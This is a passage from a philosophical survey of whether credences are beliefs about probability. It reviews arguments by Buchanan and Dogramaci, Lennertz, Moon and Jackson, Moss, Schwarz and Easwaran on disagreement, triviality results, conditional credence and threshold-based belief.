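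Lennertz (2023), in *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*, accepts that the proposition has to change with the evidence. He compares this to how someone who thinks "I am sitting on the couch now", and thinks it again ten minutes later, has believed two different propositions with no extra effort. He then offers several ways to explain how Rosa and Tom can still disagree. When they talk, they may presuppose that they have the same evidence, or they may be talking about the evidence they will have by the time they need an answer. Or Tom may be rejecting something that Rosa only suggested, such as that 1/2 is the probability given everything they know between them.

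These proposals are about conversations, but Buchanan and Dogramaci want to explain how you can disagree even with an eavesdropper you will never meet and whose evidence you have no thoughts about. One could reply that there is no real disagreement in such a case, but if Rosa found out that Tom had seen part of the die, she would probably adopt his figure, which suggests that she takes them both to have been answering the same question.

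### Truth relative to a body of evidence

Buchanan and Dogramaci keep the idea that Rosa and Tom have beliefs about evidential probability, but change what it takes for such a belief to be true. The belief that it is raining is true or false relative to a possible world, a complete way things might be. They propose that a belief about probability is instead true or false relative to a pair ⟨w, i⟩ of a possible world w and a body of evidence i. The world determines how plausible each proposition is before any evidence comes in, and conditionalizing on i then gives the proposition's probability at that pair. The belief that "even" is 1/2 likely is true at ⟨w, i⟩ exactly when "even" has probability 1/2 there.

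A proposition has only one probability at any given pair, so Rosa's and Tom's beliefs can't both be true at the same pair. In that sense they are incompatible.

Buchanan and Dogramaci adapt MacFarlane's theory of assessment-sensitive truth to explain whose evidence counts when someone calls a belief true without mentioning any evidence. On this theory, no one's evidence has a special status. Instead, an assessor should count a belief about probability as true exactly when the probability it gives matches the probability on the assessor's own present evidence, no matter who has the belief or when. If a third person, Uma, lifts the cup and sees a 4, she should assess everyone's beliefs about the probability of a 4 by her own evidence, which now includes what she saw.

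| Assessor | Probability of "even" on the assessor's evidence | Rosa's belief (1/2) | Tom's belief (2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1/2 | True | False |
| Tom | 2/3 | False | True |
| Uma | 1 | False | False |

All three should say that Rosa and Tom can't both be right. The norm also applies when someone changes their mind, because once Rosa learns what Tom saw, she should count her earlier belief as false.

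None of this requires Rosa to think about evidence. John Perry distinguished what a belief is *about* from what it merely *concerns*, meaning anything that affects whether it is true. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, though only one of them is right. Their beliefs concern time zones but aren't about them, since neither child has ever thought about time zones. Similarly, Rosa's belief concerns evidence but is about the die. To restore the disagreement, Buchanan and Dogramaci also need the norm that every belief about probability be assessed from a single point of view. Perry's distinction isn't enough on its own, since the two children don't contradict each other.

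Even if Rosa's belief counts as false, she was not irrational, because she responded correctly to what she knew. But before she lifts the cup, she knows that whatever she sees will make the probability of "even" 0 or 1. On this view, she therefore knows that she will soon have to count her present belief as false, and that she will be right to do so by the only standard there is. With most beliefs, that would be a reason to give them up now. Buchanan and Dogramaci have to say that beliefs about probability are an exception, because for now Rosa should judge by the evidence she has.

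Buchanan and Dogramaci extend their account to conditional credences, such as a credence of 0.9 that the match will be off given that it rains. They put the probability inside the conditional, so that you believe that, if it rains, it is 0.9 probable that the match will be off. When you learn that it is raining, you can infer by *modus ponens* (from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B") that it is 0.9 probable that the match will be off, as conditionalization requires. The alternative, a belief that the conditional itself is 0.9 probable, faces a problem. David Lewis proved that if the probability of a conditional always equalled the conditional probability, rain would make no difference to how probable it was that the match would be off.

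But conditionals of this kind also violate another rule of classical logic, reasoning by cases. Suppose a couple have two children, at least one of whom is a girl. The probability that both are girls is 1/3. If the older child is a girl, the probability is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger child is a girl. At least one of them is a girl, so reasoning by cases gives 1/2, which is wrong. Michael Titelbaum takes this as an objection to identifying conditional credences with beliefs in such conditionals. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that ordinary speakers use these conditionals whatever credences turn out to be, so every theorist has to restrict reasoning by cases.

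### What people say

Buchanan and Dogramaci also offer positive arguments, beginning with how people report confidence. Outside philosophy, people say that Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain, which sounds like a report of a belief about a chance. Verbs such as "doubt" seem to grade the attitude itself, but there are far too few of them to cover every degree. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that "Willem is 90% confident that it will rain" is invented language. Lennertz sides with them in the debate, but he treats "Amy is 50% confident" as one of two natural ways to report a credence. If he is right, simple reports don't favour either view.

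More complicated sentences are better evidence. "If I'm a brain in a vat, it's likely that the world is a sad place" may well be true. "If I'm a brain in a vat, I'm confident that the world is a sad place" is probably false, because a deceived brain would be as cheerful about the world as I am now. So one can't always replace talk of likelihood with talk of how confident someone is. Lennertz adds the example of Amy, who thinks it is 50% likely that her package has arrived if it is at least twice as likely that the mailman is back from vacation as that the post office lost the package. On the belief-first view, this is one belief with a complicated content. A traditional theorist could posit a new kind of attitude for every such construction, or could say that the sentence describes Amy's credences taken as a whole. Lennertz finds the second option more promising, but he is unsure whether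 it works for people with incoherent credences.

Assertion provides a further argument. People either assert something or they don't, so someone who says that it will very probably rain has not asserted "it will rain" more strongly than someone who says that it probably won't. The probability has to be part of what they assert. If you trust a person who tells you that rain is likely, you can believe what she told you, so what you believe must also include a probability.

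The argument gives good reason to think that people have beliefs about probability, but a traditional Bayesian can accept this and deny that these beliefs are credences. Perhaps when you believe the forecaster, you acquire a belief that rain is likely, and this belief raises your credence in rain. To rule this out, Buchanan and Dogramaci need the claim that reports such as "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain" describe the same state that guides his decisions. Titelbaum makes the related point that even if people never used the word "probability" to express their degrees of confidence, those degrees might still exist and matter to a theory of rational choice.

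### Why exact credences are hard to find

Most people can tell that they are fairly sure it will rain, but not whether their credence is 0.86 or 0.87. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's view, there may be no fact about which it is. Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall without giving his exact height, so there is no fact about what that height was. Similarly, you can represent rain as likely without representing exactly how likely it is.

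If your credence is instead the degree of a real attitude, you would expect it to have an exact value, as a real person's height does. Buchanan and Dogramaci find it odd that this value would be hidden from you. You can feel exactly how cold your hands are, even if you can't put a number on it, and you can usually tell whether you fear something or only wonder about it. Treating a credence as a range, say from 0.8 to 0.9, doesn't avoid the problem, because the ends of the range are exact too, and people can't detect those either.

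Desire is a problem for this argument. Few people could say exactly how much more they want a week by the sea than a new bicycle, yet it is natural to think that desire itself comes in degrees. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that the more plausibly an attitude has degrees of its own, the easier it is to introspect them, citing fear in support. But unlike fear, desire need not come with a feeling whose intensity one can notice. Buchanan and Dogramaci also acknowledge Scott Sturgeon's proposal that credences are themselves fuzzy and Anna Mahtani's proposal that the word "credence" is vague. They claim that their own explanation is elegant, not that it is the only one possible.

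Carr suggests that introspection could never settle whether credences are beliefs about probability. She explores a theory of mind on which we assign contents to mental states as we assign numbers to temperatures, to keep track of how the states behave. We can record a bird's speed and direction separately or combine them into a single velocity. If the choice between putting the probability in the content and putting it in the attitude is like that, there is no further fact for the believer to notice.

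### Probabilism as consistency

Suppose Pollock is very confident of rain but less confident that there will be either rain or snow. This is irrational, but on the traditional view it is not obvious why, since the propositions "it will rain" and "it will rain or snow" are consistent. Bayesians have therefore offered more elaborate arguments, for example that someone with these credences would accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Buchanan and Dogramaci find it strange to need decision theory to explain what is wrong with such a state of mind. On their view, Pollock is irrational because he believes both that rain is likely and that rain or snow is less likely, and these beliefs can't both be true.

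Lennertz doubts that the explanation is this simple. It works only if the everyday concept of probability obeys the mathematical laws. Take someone who is 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't. Her beliefs are inconsistent if the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1. But a belief-first theorist may need an argument that the everyday concept works this way, and that argument might have to be much like the ones traditional Bayesians already give. We would also have to be able to know that the concept obeys the laws just by reflecting on it. A theorist who rejects the addition rule as a norm for confidence would then be confused about what "probable" means, which seems unfair.

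Buchanan and Dogramaci define contents as inconsistent when no pair ⟨w, i⟩ makes them all true. Each pair determines a probability function, so anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability counts as inconsistent. If each pair instead determined a measure of support that did not obey the addition rule, the 75% and 75% beliefs could be consistent. The explanation therefore depends on evidential support having the structure of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci suggest that anyone who grasps the concept of evidential support can see that it does. This is easy to accept for the rule that rain can't be more likely than rain or snow, but harder for the addition rule.

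Fred's remark about the multiplication also counts against the assumption. 567 × 123 is 69,741 in every possible world, so the equation has probability 1 on the usual reading of the laws. But before Fred works it out, he is right to call it very unlikely in the everyday sense. Either everyday probability doesn't obey the laws, or the theory has to allow for possibilities in which 567 × 123 is some other number.

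### Moss and the expressivists

Sarah Moss also thinks that people believe and assert probabilistic contents, but on her view these contents are not about evidence. A probability space is a set of possible worlds together with a function that assigns probabilities to sets of those worlds. For Moss, when you have a credence of 0.6 in rain, the content of your belief is the set of all probability spaces that give rain a probability of 0.6. As MacFarlane explains, such a content distinguishes between states of information, not states of the world. Moss sets out the theory in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, and one review of the book describes the spaces as a device for theorists that believers need not understand.

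To argue for contents of this kind, Moss imagines two demigods who believe exactly the same propositions, have the same evidence and agree about which credences it supports, but differ in how confident they are that it will rain. She concludes that they disagree about something other than a proposition. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that whether this is so depends on what one calls a proposition. If "rain is likely" expresses one, then only one demigod believes it, so Moss's case is impossible. If it doesn't, Buchanan and Dogramaci can describe the disagreement just as Moss does.

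Their main complaint is that Moss says too little about truth. A set of probability spaces has no truth conditions, so she can say only that the belief that rain is likely is true if and only if rain is likely. They want to explain what makes that belief true, but their explanation requires evidential probabilities. Moss doesn't have to assume that evidence settles how likely anything is.

Expressivists go further and deny that "It will probably rain" states a fact. They think a speaker uses it to express her high credence in rain, much as moral expressivists think "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. Seth Yalcin, who discusses this kind of expressivism in *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012), denies that it makes assertion especially mysterious, because everyone has to explain how an ordinary sentence expresses the speaker's belief. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that expressivists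 do face a special problem. They have to explain why we say that Pollock *told us* that rain is likely, as if the likelihood were part of what Pollock said. They also have to explain why a high credence in rain clashes with a low credence in rain or snow, if not because their contents conflict.

An expressivist can still accept Biconditional. She will say that believing that rain is likely goes together with having a high credence in rain because "believing that rain is likely" is just another way of describing that credence. Moon and Jackson recognise this, and defend only the claim that if sentences with "probably" express propositions, then credences are beliefs. The contradictory-sounding sentences and the similar betting behaviour therefore don't favour either their view or the expressivist's.

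## Can credence and belief about probability come apart?

If a credence is a belief about probability, nobody could have one without the other. Most objections to the belief-first view therefore describe someone who seems to be, say, 50% confident of something without believing that it is 50% probable.

### Amy's package

Jason Konek imagined that Amy, who is waiting for a package, knows it has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Lennertz fills in the details with the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1. A prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if this one ends in 1 or 3. She can multiply and subtract, so her evidence settles the matter. The last digits of the powers of 2 run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, so this prime ends in 1 and the package has arrived. But Amy hasn't noticed the pattern or done the sum, so she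 is 50% confident that the package has arrived. She still doesn't believe that its arrival is 50% probable on her evidence, because she knows that the probability is either 0 or 1.

Lennertz calls this the inscrutable evidence argument. Moon and Jackson reply to such cases that the person is unsure only about what *part* of her evidence supports. Amy also has evidence that this part is conclusive and that she can't tell whether it supports arrival or non-arrival. They would say that her total evidence supports both equally. If so, she will naturally believe that arrival is 50% probable after all.

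Buchanan and Dogramaci agree. They describe a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that disrupts her ability to interpret the data. She has one belief about how probable rain is given the data, and a second belief that rain is 50% probable. The second belief is her credence, and it may well be correct, because her relevant evidence includes what she knows about the drug.

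The reply works better for the meteorologist than for Amy. Weather data can make rain likely without guaranteeing it, so further evidence can lower its probability. Amy's evidence *entails* that the number ends in 1, and so does any larger body of evidence that contains it. If evidential probabilities obey the laws of probability, arrival has a probability of 1 on her total evidence, whatever she knows about her own limitations. Moon and Jackson could deny that everyday probability obeys these laws. Buchanan and Dogramaci would find that harder, because they rely on the laws to explain why incoherent credences are irrational.

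Traditional Bayesians also find the case awkward, since probabilism requires a credence of 1 in every truth of arithmetic. But they can say that Amy has a non-ideal credence, while belief-first theorists have to say which probability she believes to be 50%.

Lennertz develops another reply, which Moon and Jackson mention only briefly. He distinguishes believing a proposition from accepting it. To accept a proposition is to rely on it in a particular context without being committed to its truth. Someone working out where a water balloon will land may accept Newton's laws, though she believes Einstein's theory is the true one. In another of his examples, Zelda keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a tip. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, although she is sure $50 is wrong. Similarly, Amy can accept that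 arrival is 50% probable while believing that it is 0% or 100% probable. This would explain why she takes bets at even odds and asks a neighbour to look for the package.

Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence, but leans towards the view that only beliefs count. On that view, Amy merely acts like someone with a credence of 0.5. If acceptance also counts, she has that credence, but it becomes less clear why credences should obey the laws of probability. Accepting both that arrival is 45% likely and that it is 55% likely may do no harm if she would call her neighbour either way, though the two figures would support different choices about a bet at even odds.

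Neither answer explains why Amy should accept 50% rather than 90%. The obvious explanation is that she is no more confident that the number ends in 1 or 3 than that it ends in 7 or 9. But on the belief-first view, this fact about her credences has to consist in a further belief about probability. The same problem then arises, because she knows that one of these possibilities has probability 1 on her evidence and the other 0. So the argument still succeeds against anyone who thinks that credences are beliefs about evidential probability and that evidential probability obeys the usual laws.

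### Children, dogs and bees

Keith Frankish objects that we describe small children and animals as more or less confident of things, though they lack the concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that the concept need not be sophisticated, since a young child can think that her mother is probably at the shops, might be at home and couldn't be at the North Pole. Seth Yalcin observed that few people would object to the remark "Fido thinks I might give him a bone". He used the example to argue that "might" sentences don't state propositions, since Fido presumably has no thoughts about what his own knowledge leaves open. Moon and Jackson answer that Fido can have a simple concept of what might happen without thinking about knowledge, just as people can think about knowledge without being able to analyse it.

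Bees are a harder case. Suppose they always look for nectar first in a place that has it nine times out of ten, and try a place that has it half the time only if they find none. Moon and Jackson doubt that bees have beliefs about probability, but they also doubt that bees are *confident* of anything. Some mechanism in the bee may register the frequencies, much as your nerves make you pull your hand off a hot stove before you know it is hot. Moon and Jackson suggest that whenever we are willing to credit a creature with degrees of confidence, we are also willing to credit it with a simple concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci add that having a credence *should* take some sophistication, since thinking "it might rain, but the chance is low" does.

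This shows that Frankish's examples are not clear counterexamples, but the reply sets a low standard for having a concept. Normally, someone who has a concept can use it in many different thoughts. A child who can think that rain is likely should also be able to wonder whether it is likely, or to think that she will need a coat if it is. Fido may go to Fred for food before he goes to Wilma, because Fred feeds him twice as often, and still be incapable of such thoughts. If going to Fred first is all it takes to have the concept, then saying that Fido believes Fred is more likely to feed him is little more than another way of saying that he is more confident of Fred.

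### Propositions at the limit of understanding

In *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, Jackson (2021) raises an objection that applies to adults. Sally tells her mother about a quarrel between two friends: Billy claims Erica told him she knows he thinks she is angry with him. Her mother can only just follow this. Because she knows that Sally tends to take Billy's side, she is only moderately confident that it is true. If the proposition is at the limit of what she can understand, she can't understand the more complex proposition that it is *probably* true. Nobody can believe what they can't understand, so she has a credence without the matching belief about probability.

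Jackson needs only one possible person with a limit of this kind. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we normally report the mother's credence by saying that she thinks there is a fair chance that Billy is right, so they think it begs the question to assume that she could have the credence without the belief. Someone might also say that "probably" only shades a proposition, so anyone who understands the proposition can understand the shaded version. Jackson answers that the shading is then a feature of the attitude, as traditional Bayesians hold.

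Belief-first theorists have a better reply, which draws on a parallel with disbelief. If disbelieving something is believing its negation, Jackson's argument seems to imply that people can believe some propositions that they can't disbelieve. She prefers to treat disbelief as a separate attitude, but she also suggests that "not" may not add the kind of complexity that matters. She grants that Sally's mother could probably understand the negation of what Sally said, though perhaps not a further report of what someone feels about it. A belief-first theorist can say the same about "probably". Sally's sentence is hard to follow because one has to keep track of who thinks what about whom, and "probably" doesn't add another person. Jackson thinks that phrases such as "it is 0.7 probable that" add more complexity than "not" does. They may, but few people have such an exact credence in a sentence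 they can barely follow.

### Conditional credence and triviality

Suppose you are 30% confident that it will rain. You are 90% confident that the match will be cancelled if it rains, and 10% confident that it will be cancelled if it doesn't. Your credence that the match will be cancelled is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, but your *conditional* credence that it will be cancelled, given rain, is 0.9.

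Because of Lewis's result, this conditional credence can't be the belief that "if it rains, the match will be off" is 90% probable. Equating the two relies on the principle that one's credence in a conditional should equal the corresponding conditional credence. Goldstein and Santorio (2021) call this principle Stalnaker's Thesis in *Probability for Epistemic Modalities* and describe it as intuitive.

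Lewis's proof treats the conditional as a proposition with a credence of its own. By the law of total probability, your credence in it is a weighted average of your credence in it given that the match is off and your credence in it given that the match is on. The weights are your credences that the match will be off (0.34) and that it will be on (0.66). If Stalnaker's Thesis also holds for these conditional credences, the conditional has credence 1 given that the match is off, because the match is then off whether or not it rains. By the same reasoning, the conditional has credence 0 given that the match is on. Your credence in the conditional is therefore 0.34, although by Stalnaker's Thesis it should be 0.9.

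Buchanan and Dogramaci, who put the probability inside the conditional, also describe a conditional credence as a belief held under a supposition. For example, you suppose that it will rain and, within that supposition, believe that the match is 90% likely to be off. People reason under suppositions all the time, and they can do so without the concept of conditional probability, which many never learn. Buchanan and Dogramaci reject Lewis's use of the law of total probability because his weights are right for a proposition with a credence of its own, but the weights for a belief held under the supposition of rain must be assigned under that supposition too.

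| How the conditional credence is treated | Weight if the match is off | Weight if the match is on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As credence in a conditional proposition | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 × 0.34 + 0 × 0.66 = 0.34 |
| As belief under the supposition of rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 |

Other triviality proofs concern beliefs about probability directly. In one of these, Goldstein assumes that "rain is 60% likely" always expresses the same proposition, that people believe it exactly when their credence in rain is 0.6, and that believing something is having a credence in it above some threshold. Take someone whose credence in rain is 0.6. If she learned whether it was raining, her credence in rain would become 1 or 0. Either way, she would no longer believe that rain was 60% likely, so her credence in that claim would not be above the threshold. Her present credence in the claim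 is a weighted average of the credences she would have in these two cases, so it is not above the threshold either. She therefore doesn't believe that rain is 60% likely, which contradicts the second assumption.

Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that such proofs assume that what people believe is always a set of possible worlds, whereas they think beliefs about probability also depend on a body of evidence. This reply has a drawback. Goldstein (2021) develops a theory that assigns probabilities to sets of pairs of an information state and a world. The theory avoids triviality, but it allows a rational person to become irrational by conditionalizing. For example, if someone is certain that rain is 60% likely and only conditionalizes on its raining, she will be certain of rain and still certain that it is 60% likely. To remain rational, she must also give up her old belief about how likely rain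 is. Buchanan and Dogramaci can explain why, because their norm for truth requires her to now count that belief as false, but they need this norm in addition to *modus ponens*.

Lennertz, in *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*, keeps ordinary propositions but denies that "rain is 60% likely" always expresses the same one. Each person with a credence of 0.6 in rain may believe some proposition about its probability without all of them believing the same one, just as everyone can have a mother without one woman being everyone's mother.

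He gives a small model to show that this is consistent. There are three equally probable possibilities, and it rains in the first two. If you learn that the second is not actual, your credence in rain falls to 0.5, and the relevant belief is that either the first or the third is actual. If you learn instead that the first is not actual, your credence in rain is again 0.5, but the relevant belief is that either the second or the third is actual. In each case, the relevant belief is just a belief in what you have learned. It would also have to be your credence in everything else, such as your 0.5 credence that the third possibility is actual. So the model shows that the triviality results do not refute the view, but it doesn't make it easier to see how each credence could be its own belief about probability.

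### Confidence that goes against the evidence

A nervous passenger may be very confident that her plane will crash while knowing that a crash is very unlikely on her evidence. Her state resembles epistemic akrasia. One form of akrasia, according to Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, is believing something while also believing that rationality forbids believing it. On Moon and Jackson's version, which ties each credence to the believer's own evidence, the passenger would have to believe both that a crash is likely on her evidence and that it isn't.

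Buchanan and Dogramaci can say more simply that she believes a crash is likely, which is different from believing that it is likely *on her evidence*. The first belief makes her refuse to board, while her belief about the evidence is a judgment about how confident it is reasonable to be. They would call her irrational, but she does not contradict herself. They add that such a mismatch may even be reasonable for someone who can't tell exactly what her evidence is.

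Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a rational person's confidence can differ from what her evidence supports. Suppose that on Monday you start building a copy of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. The copy has the same experiences and apparent memories as you, so on some common assumptions your evidence is now neutral about which of the two you are. But you knew on Monday that all this would happen, and you didn't see it as a reason to doubt that you would still be an ordinary person on Friday. Schwarz concludes that you should stay confident that you are an ordinary person. If you became undecided, you could be sure to lose money. On Monday, you would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you went to school, and later you would sell it back for $0.60.

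In a related case, aliens make a distant duplicate of Earth and, ten years later, turn everyone on the original into brains in vats. Schwarz thinks that if you know all this, then after ten years you should be confident that you are a brain in a vat, even if evidence like yours makes it much more probable that you are an ordinary person on the duplicate.

Schwarz uses cases like these to object to the belief-first view. He says the objection doesn't depend on whether he is right about what is rational. It requires only that we can understand someone who bets that she is a brain in a vat, says she is confident of it, and judges it improbable on her evidence. If "she has a credence of 0.9" *meant* "she believes that the evidential probability is 0.9", we could not make sense of her. Carnap thought that credences ought to match evidential probabilities, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti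 disagreed, but none of them thought that the two match by definition.

Buchanan and Dogramaci could say, as they do about akrasia, that this person believes she is probably a brain in a vat but does not believe that this is probable on her evidence. But unlike the nervous passenger, she thinks her confidence is exactly right. By their norm, she ought to assess any belief about probability by her present evidence, and so count her own belief as false. Their reply allows for the mismatch, but it treats a considered view about rationality as an obvious error.

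### Does an identity claim avoid the objection?

Belief-first theorists can also reply that their claim is about what credences are, not what the word "credence" means. Lennertz says this explicitly, and takes the word to mean the same as "degree of confidence". Moon and Jackson likewise say that having a credence "just is" having a certain belief. People could intelligibly wonder whether water was H2O, even though water is H2O. Similarly, being able to conceive of a mismatch between credence and belief about probability doesn't refute the claim that they are identical.

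If a person's credence could really differ from her belief about probability, the two could not be the same state. When someone seems to imagine water that isn't H2O, we can say that she is really imagining a different liquid that looks like water. A belief-first theorist would similarly have to say that the person who bets on being a brain in a vat has something that only resembles a high credence. This is difficult to defend, because what a state does seems to be what makes it a credence. Buchanan and Dogramaci use "credence" for whatever state Bayesian theories correctly describe, and the bettor's confidence guides her choices just as decision theory says a credence should.

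The comparison with water also fails if Carr is right that whether we assign a degree to the content or to the attitude depends on which is more useful for theorizing, since credences would then have no hidden nature to discover. The identity claim therefore avoids the objection as Schwarz states it, but his cases still count against Moon and Jackson's version unless they can show that the people he describes could not exist.

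### Schwarz's repair

Schwarz then repairs Buchanan and Dogramaci's account. The person who is confident against her evidence might well say "I'm probably a brain in a vat", so he thinks the truth of such a claim can't depend on a body of evidence. He makes it depend on a probability measure, a function that assigns a probability to each proposition. "Rain has probability 0.6" is true relative to a measure exactly when that measure assigns 0.6 to rain, whether or not it reflects anyone's evidence. She can then think that she is probably a brain in a vat without being wrong about what her evidence supports. Amy, too, can believe that arrival is 50% probable while knowing that her evidence settles it, though a measure that obeys the laws of probability still can't assign 0.5 to a truth of arithmetic.

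With this change, Schwarz is willing to grant that having a credence of 0.6 in rain is equivalent to believing that the probability of rain is 0.6. But he doubts that the equivalence reduces credence to belief. Ordinary beliefs represent the world as being a certain way. On the repaired account, the belief that the probability of rain is 0.6 does not, because the world alone doesn't determine whether it is true. If we can explain the belief only by saying that the person has a credence of 0.6 in rain, we have explained credence in terms of itself. An equivalence also holds in both directions, so we could equally use it to explain beliefs about probability in terms of credence.

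Buchanan and Dogramaci's original account does better here, since one can understand what it is for evidence to support rain without already having the concept of credence. But a person's views about her evidence may not match her confidence, which is how the first objection arose. The same mismatch can occur if probability claims are about something other than evidence. If they are not about anything in the world, it is hard to see what a belief about probability consists in besides the person's confidence. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the view, and a successful version would have to avoid both problems.

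### Idle beliefs and numbers

Schwarz also objects that, on this view, most beliefs don't affect what a person should do. In standard decision theory, that depends only on credences and utilities. If credences are beliefs about probability, then Sam's belief that he is 99% likely to get across the chasm affects whether he should try, but his belief that he *will* get across does not. One could revise decision theory to give beliefs of the second kind a role, but then beliefs about probability would no longer play exactly the role that the standard theory gives to credence.

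Revising the theory may not be so bad. Moon and Jackson discuss someone who has seen a colleague's coat. If a friend asks, she simply believes that the colleague is in the office, but if the police ask during a murder investigation, she considers how likely it is. Outright beliefs would then save effort when little is at stake. Greco and Wedgwood, who are not belief-first theorists, give outright belief a similar role, and anyone who thinks that there are outright beliefs has to explain what they are for. The problem is just harder for the belief-first view, because on that view the beliefs that guide action and those that don't are states of the same kind.

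Schwarz's remaining objection is that credences are not really numerical. We measure them from 0 to 1 by convention, and could instead use a scale from 0 to 100 or the logarithms of probabilities. He finds comparativism attractive, and the theory of measurement explains how numbers can represent comparisons such as being more confident of rain than of snow. But according to Schwarz, it does not explain how outright beliefs about a numerical function could represent these comparisons.

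This objection is strongest against a version on which every credence is a belief with a number in its content. Moon and Jackson also allow beliefs without numbers, such as the belief that rain is more likely than snow, and Buchanan and Dogramaci say that a comparative belief is sometimes the only credence a person has. Numbers could represent a pattern of such beliefs just as well as they represent a pattern of comparisons in confidence. The choice of scale need not matter either, since whatever makes it true that rain is 60% likely also makes it true that the odds on rain are 3 to 2. But Schwarz can still ask what it is to believe that rain is more likely than snow, if believing this is neither a belief about the evidence nor just being more confident of rain than of snow.

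## Can credence be built from patterns of belief, tendencies to believe or comparisons of confidence?

A belief-first theorist can account for credences using a person's whole set of outright beliefs, without matching each credence with a single belief about probability. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) asks whether some probability function and threshold would yield exactly the outright beliefs a person has. If so, we can describe her as if she had credences, although only the beliefs are fundamental.

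### Easwaran's construction

Easwaran scores beliefs as Dorst later did: a true belief adds R to the score and a false one subtracts W. A person doesn't know which possible situation is actual, so she can't just pick the beliefs that would score highest. But she can rule out some sets of beliefs without knowing. Suppose again that exactly one of Amy, Ben and Cal will win a race, and that a spectator believes "Amy will win" but not "Amy or Ben will win". Believing the second instead of the first would give her a higher score if Ben won and the same score otherwise. Easwaran calls a set of beliefs strongly coherent if no other set does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one.

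Now suppose that R is 1 and W is 3, which makes the threshold 0.75. The spectator believes that someone will win and that Amy or Ben will win, and she has no other beliefs about the race. Each of these probability functions fits her beliefs:

| Amy | Ben | Cal | Amy or Ben | Amy or Cal | Ben or Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
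| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Any one of these functions is enough to show that her beliefs are strongly coherent. She believes exactly the propositions to which the function in the top row gives a probability above 0.75, so no other set of beliefs has a higher expected score according to that function. A set that did at least as well in every situation and better in one would have a higher expected score, because the function gives each runner some chance of winning. So no such set exists, and her beliefs are strongly coherent.

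Easwaran therefore proves that beliefs which fit a function of this kind are coherent. To recover credences from coherent beliefs, he would need the converse, that every coherent set of beliefs fits some probability function. This is true with three possible situations but can fail with four. Suppose that Dee joins the race and W falls to 1.2, so that the threshold is about 0.545. The spectator now believes that Ben will lose, that Cal will lose and that Dee will lose, and has no other belief except that someone will win. A computer search found that these beliefs are strongly coherent, but no probability function fits them. She doesn't believe that Amy will lose, so the probability that one of the other three will win is at most 0.545. The two least likely winners among those three have at most two thirds of that probability between them, or about 0.364. The probability that both will lose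 is therefore at least 0.636, which is above the threshold, but she doesn't believe that both will lose.

With four situations, such cases disappear if the penalty for a false belief is at least three times the reward for a true one. Easwaran conjectures that, in general, beliefs fit a probability function if they would stay coherent no matter how the propositions were weighted by importance. Rothschild's *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems* (2021) characterises the sets of beliefs that satisfy the Lockean thesis in two other ways, using betting dispositions and accuracy scores.

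### Is the recovered function real?

The functions in the table differ on whether Amy or Ben is more likely to win, and Easwaran accepts this. He regards a probability function as a tool for summarising beliefs, and if one function fits a person's beliefs without putting anything exactly at the threshold, infinitely many do. He therefore doesn't have to explain why credences are so precise. When a Bayesian says that your credence in heads is exactly 1/2, Easwaran answers that you believe the *chance* of heads is 1/2 and have no belief that the coin will land heads.

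But sometimes it seems to matter which function is correct. Suppose W fell from 3 to 1.2 in the race with three runners. With the function in the top row, the spectator would then believe that Amy will win, but with the one in the middle row, she would believe that Ben will. Easwaran recognises that his view doesn't determine which function is correct. He suggests that she may be free to adopt either belief, but also that this could be a problem for the whole approach.

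Having more beliefs narrows the range of credence functions that fit them. Sam should cross the chasm if his credence that he will get across is 0.999, but not if it is 0.99. Suppose there is also a fair lottery with 1,000 numbered tickets, and the threshold for belief is still 0.75. At a credence of 0.99, Sam would believe "I will get across and the winning number is at most *n*" only if *n* was 758 or more. At 0.999, he would believe it if *n* was 751 or more. So whether he should cross would depend on whether he believes, for instance, that he will get across and the winning number is at most 755. Few people have opinions like this, and anyone who does seems to have them *because* of how sure he is of his footing. Easwaran grants that he has yet to explain how beliefs guide action without numerical credences.

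Easwaran also tries to explain greater confidence in terms of beliefs. If you believe both *p* and *q*, you may also believe "*p* and *r*" but not "*q* and *r*", which shows that you are more confident in *p*. As it stands, the test gives contradictory results. Suppose an author believes *p* and believes *q*, but doesn't believe "*p* and *q*". If *r* is *p*, she believes "*p* and *p*" but not "*q* and *p*", so the test implies that she is more confident in *p*. If *r* is *q*, it implies that she is more confident in *q*. Easwaran's companion test, for propositions that a person doesn't believe, is safer. If she believes "*p* or *r*" but not "*q* or *r*", and *r* is incompatible with both *p* and *q*, then no probability function that fits her beliefs can make *q* more probable than *p*. Easwaran says that the exact conditions need more work.

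### Credence as a tendency to believe

Kauss proposes in *Credence as doxastic tendency* that your credence in a proposition is your tendency toward believing it. Someone who has no belief about whether it will rain, for example, may still be close to believing that it will. On this view, belief looks like the limiting case, in which nothing holds the tendency back. This formally resembles the certainty view but reverses the order of explanation, since it takes belief as basic and explains credence as how close someone is to believing.

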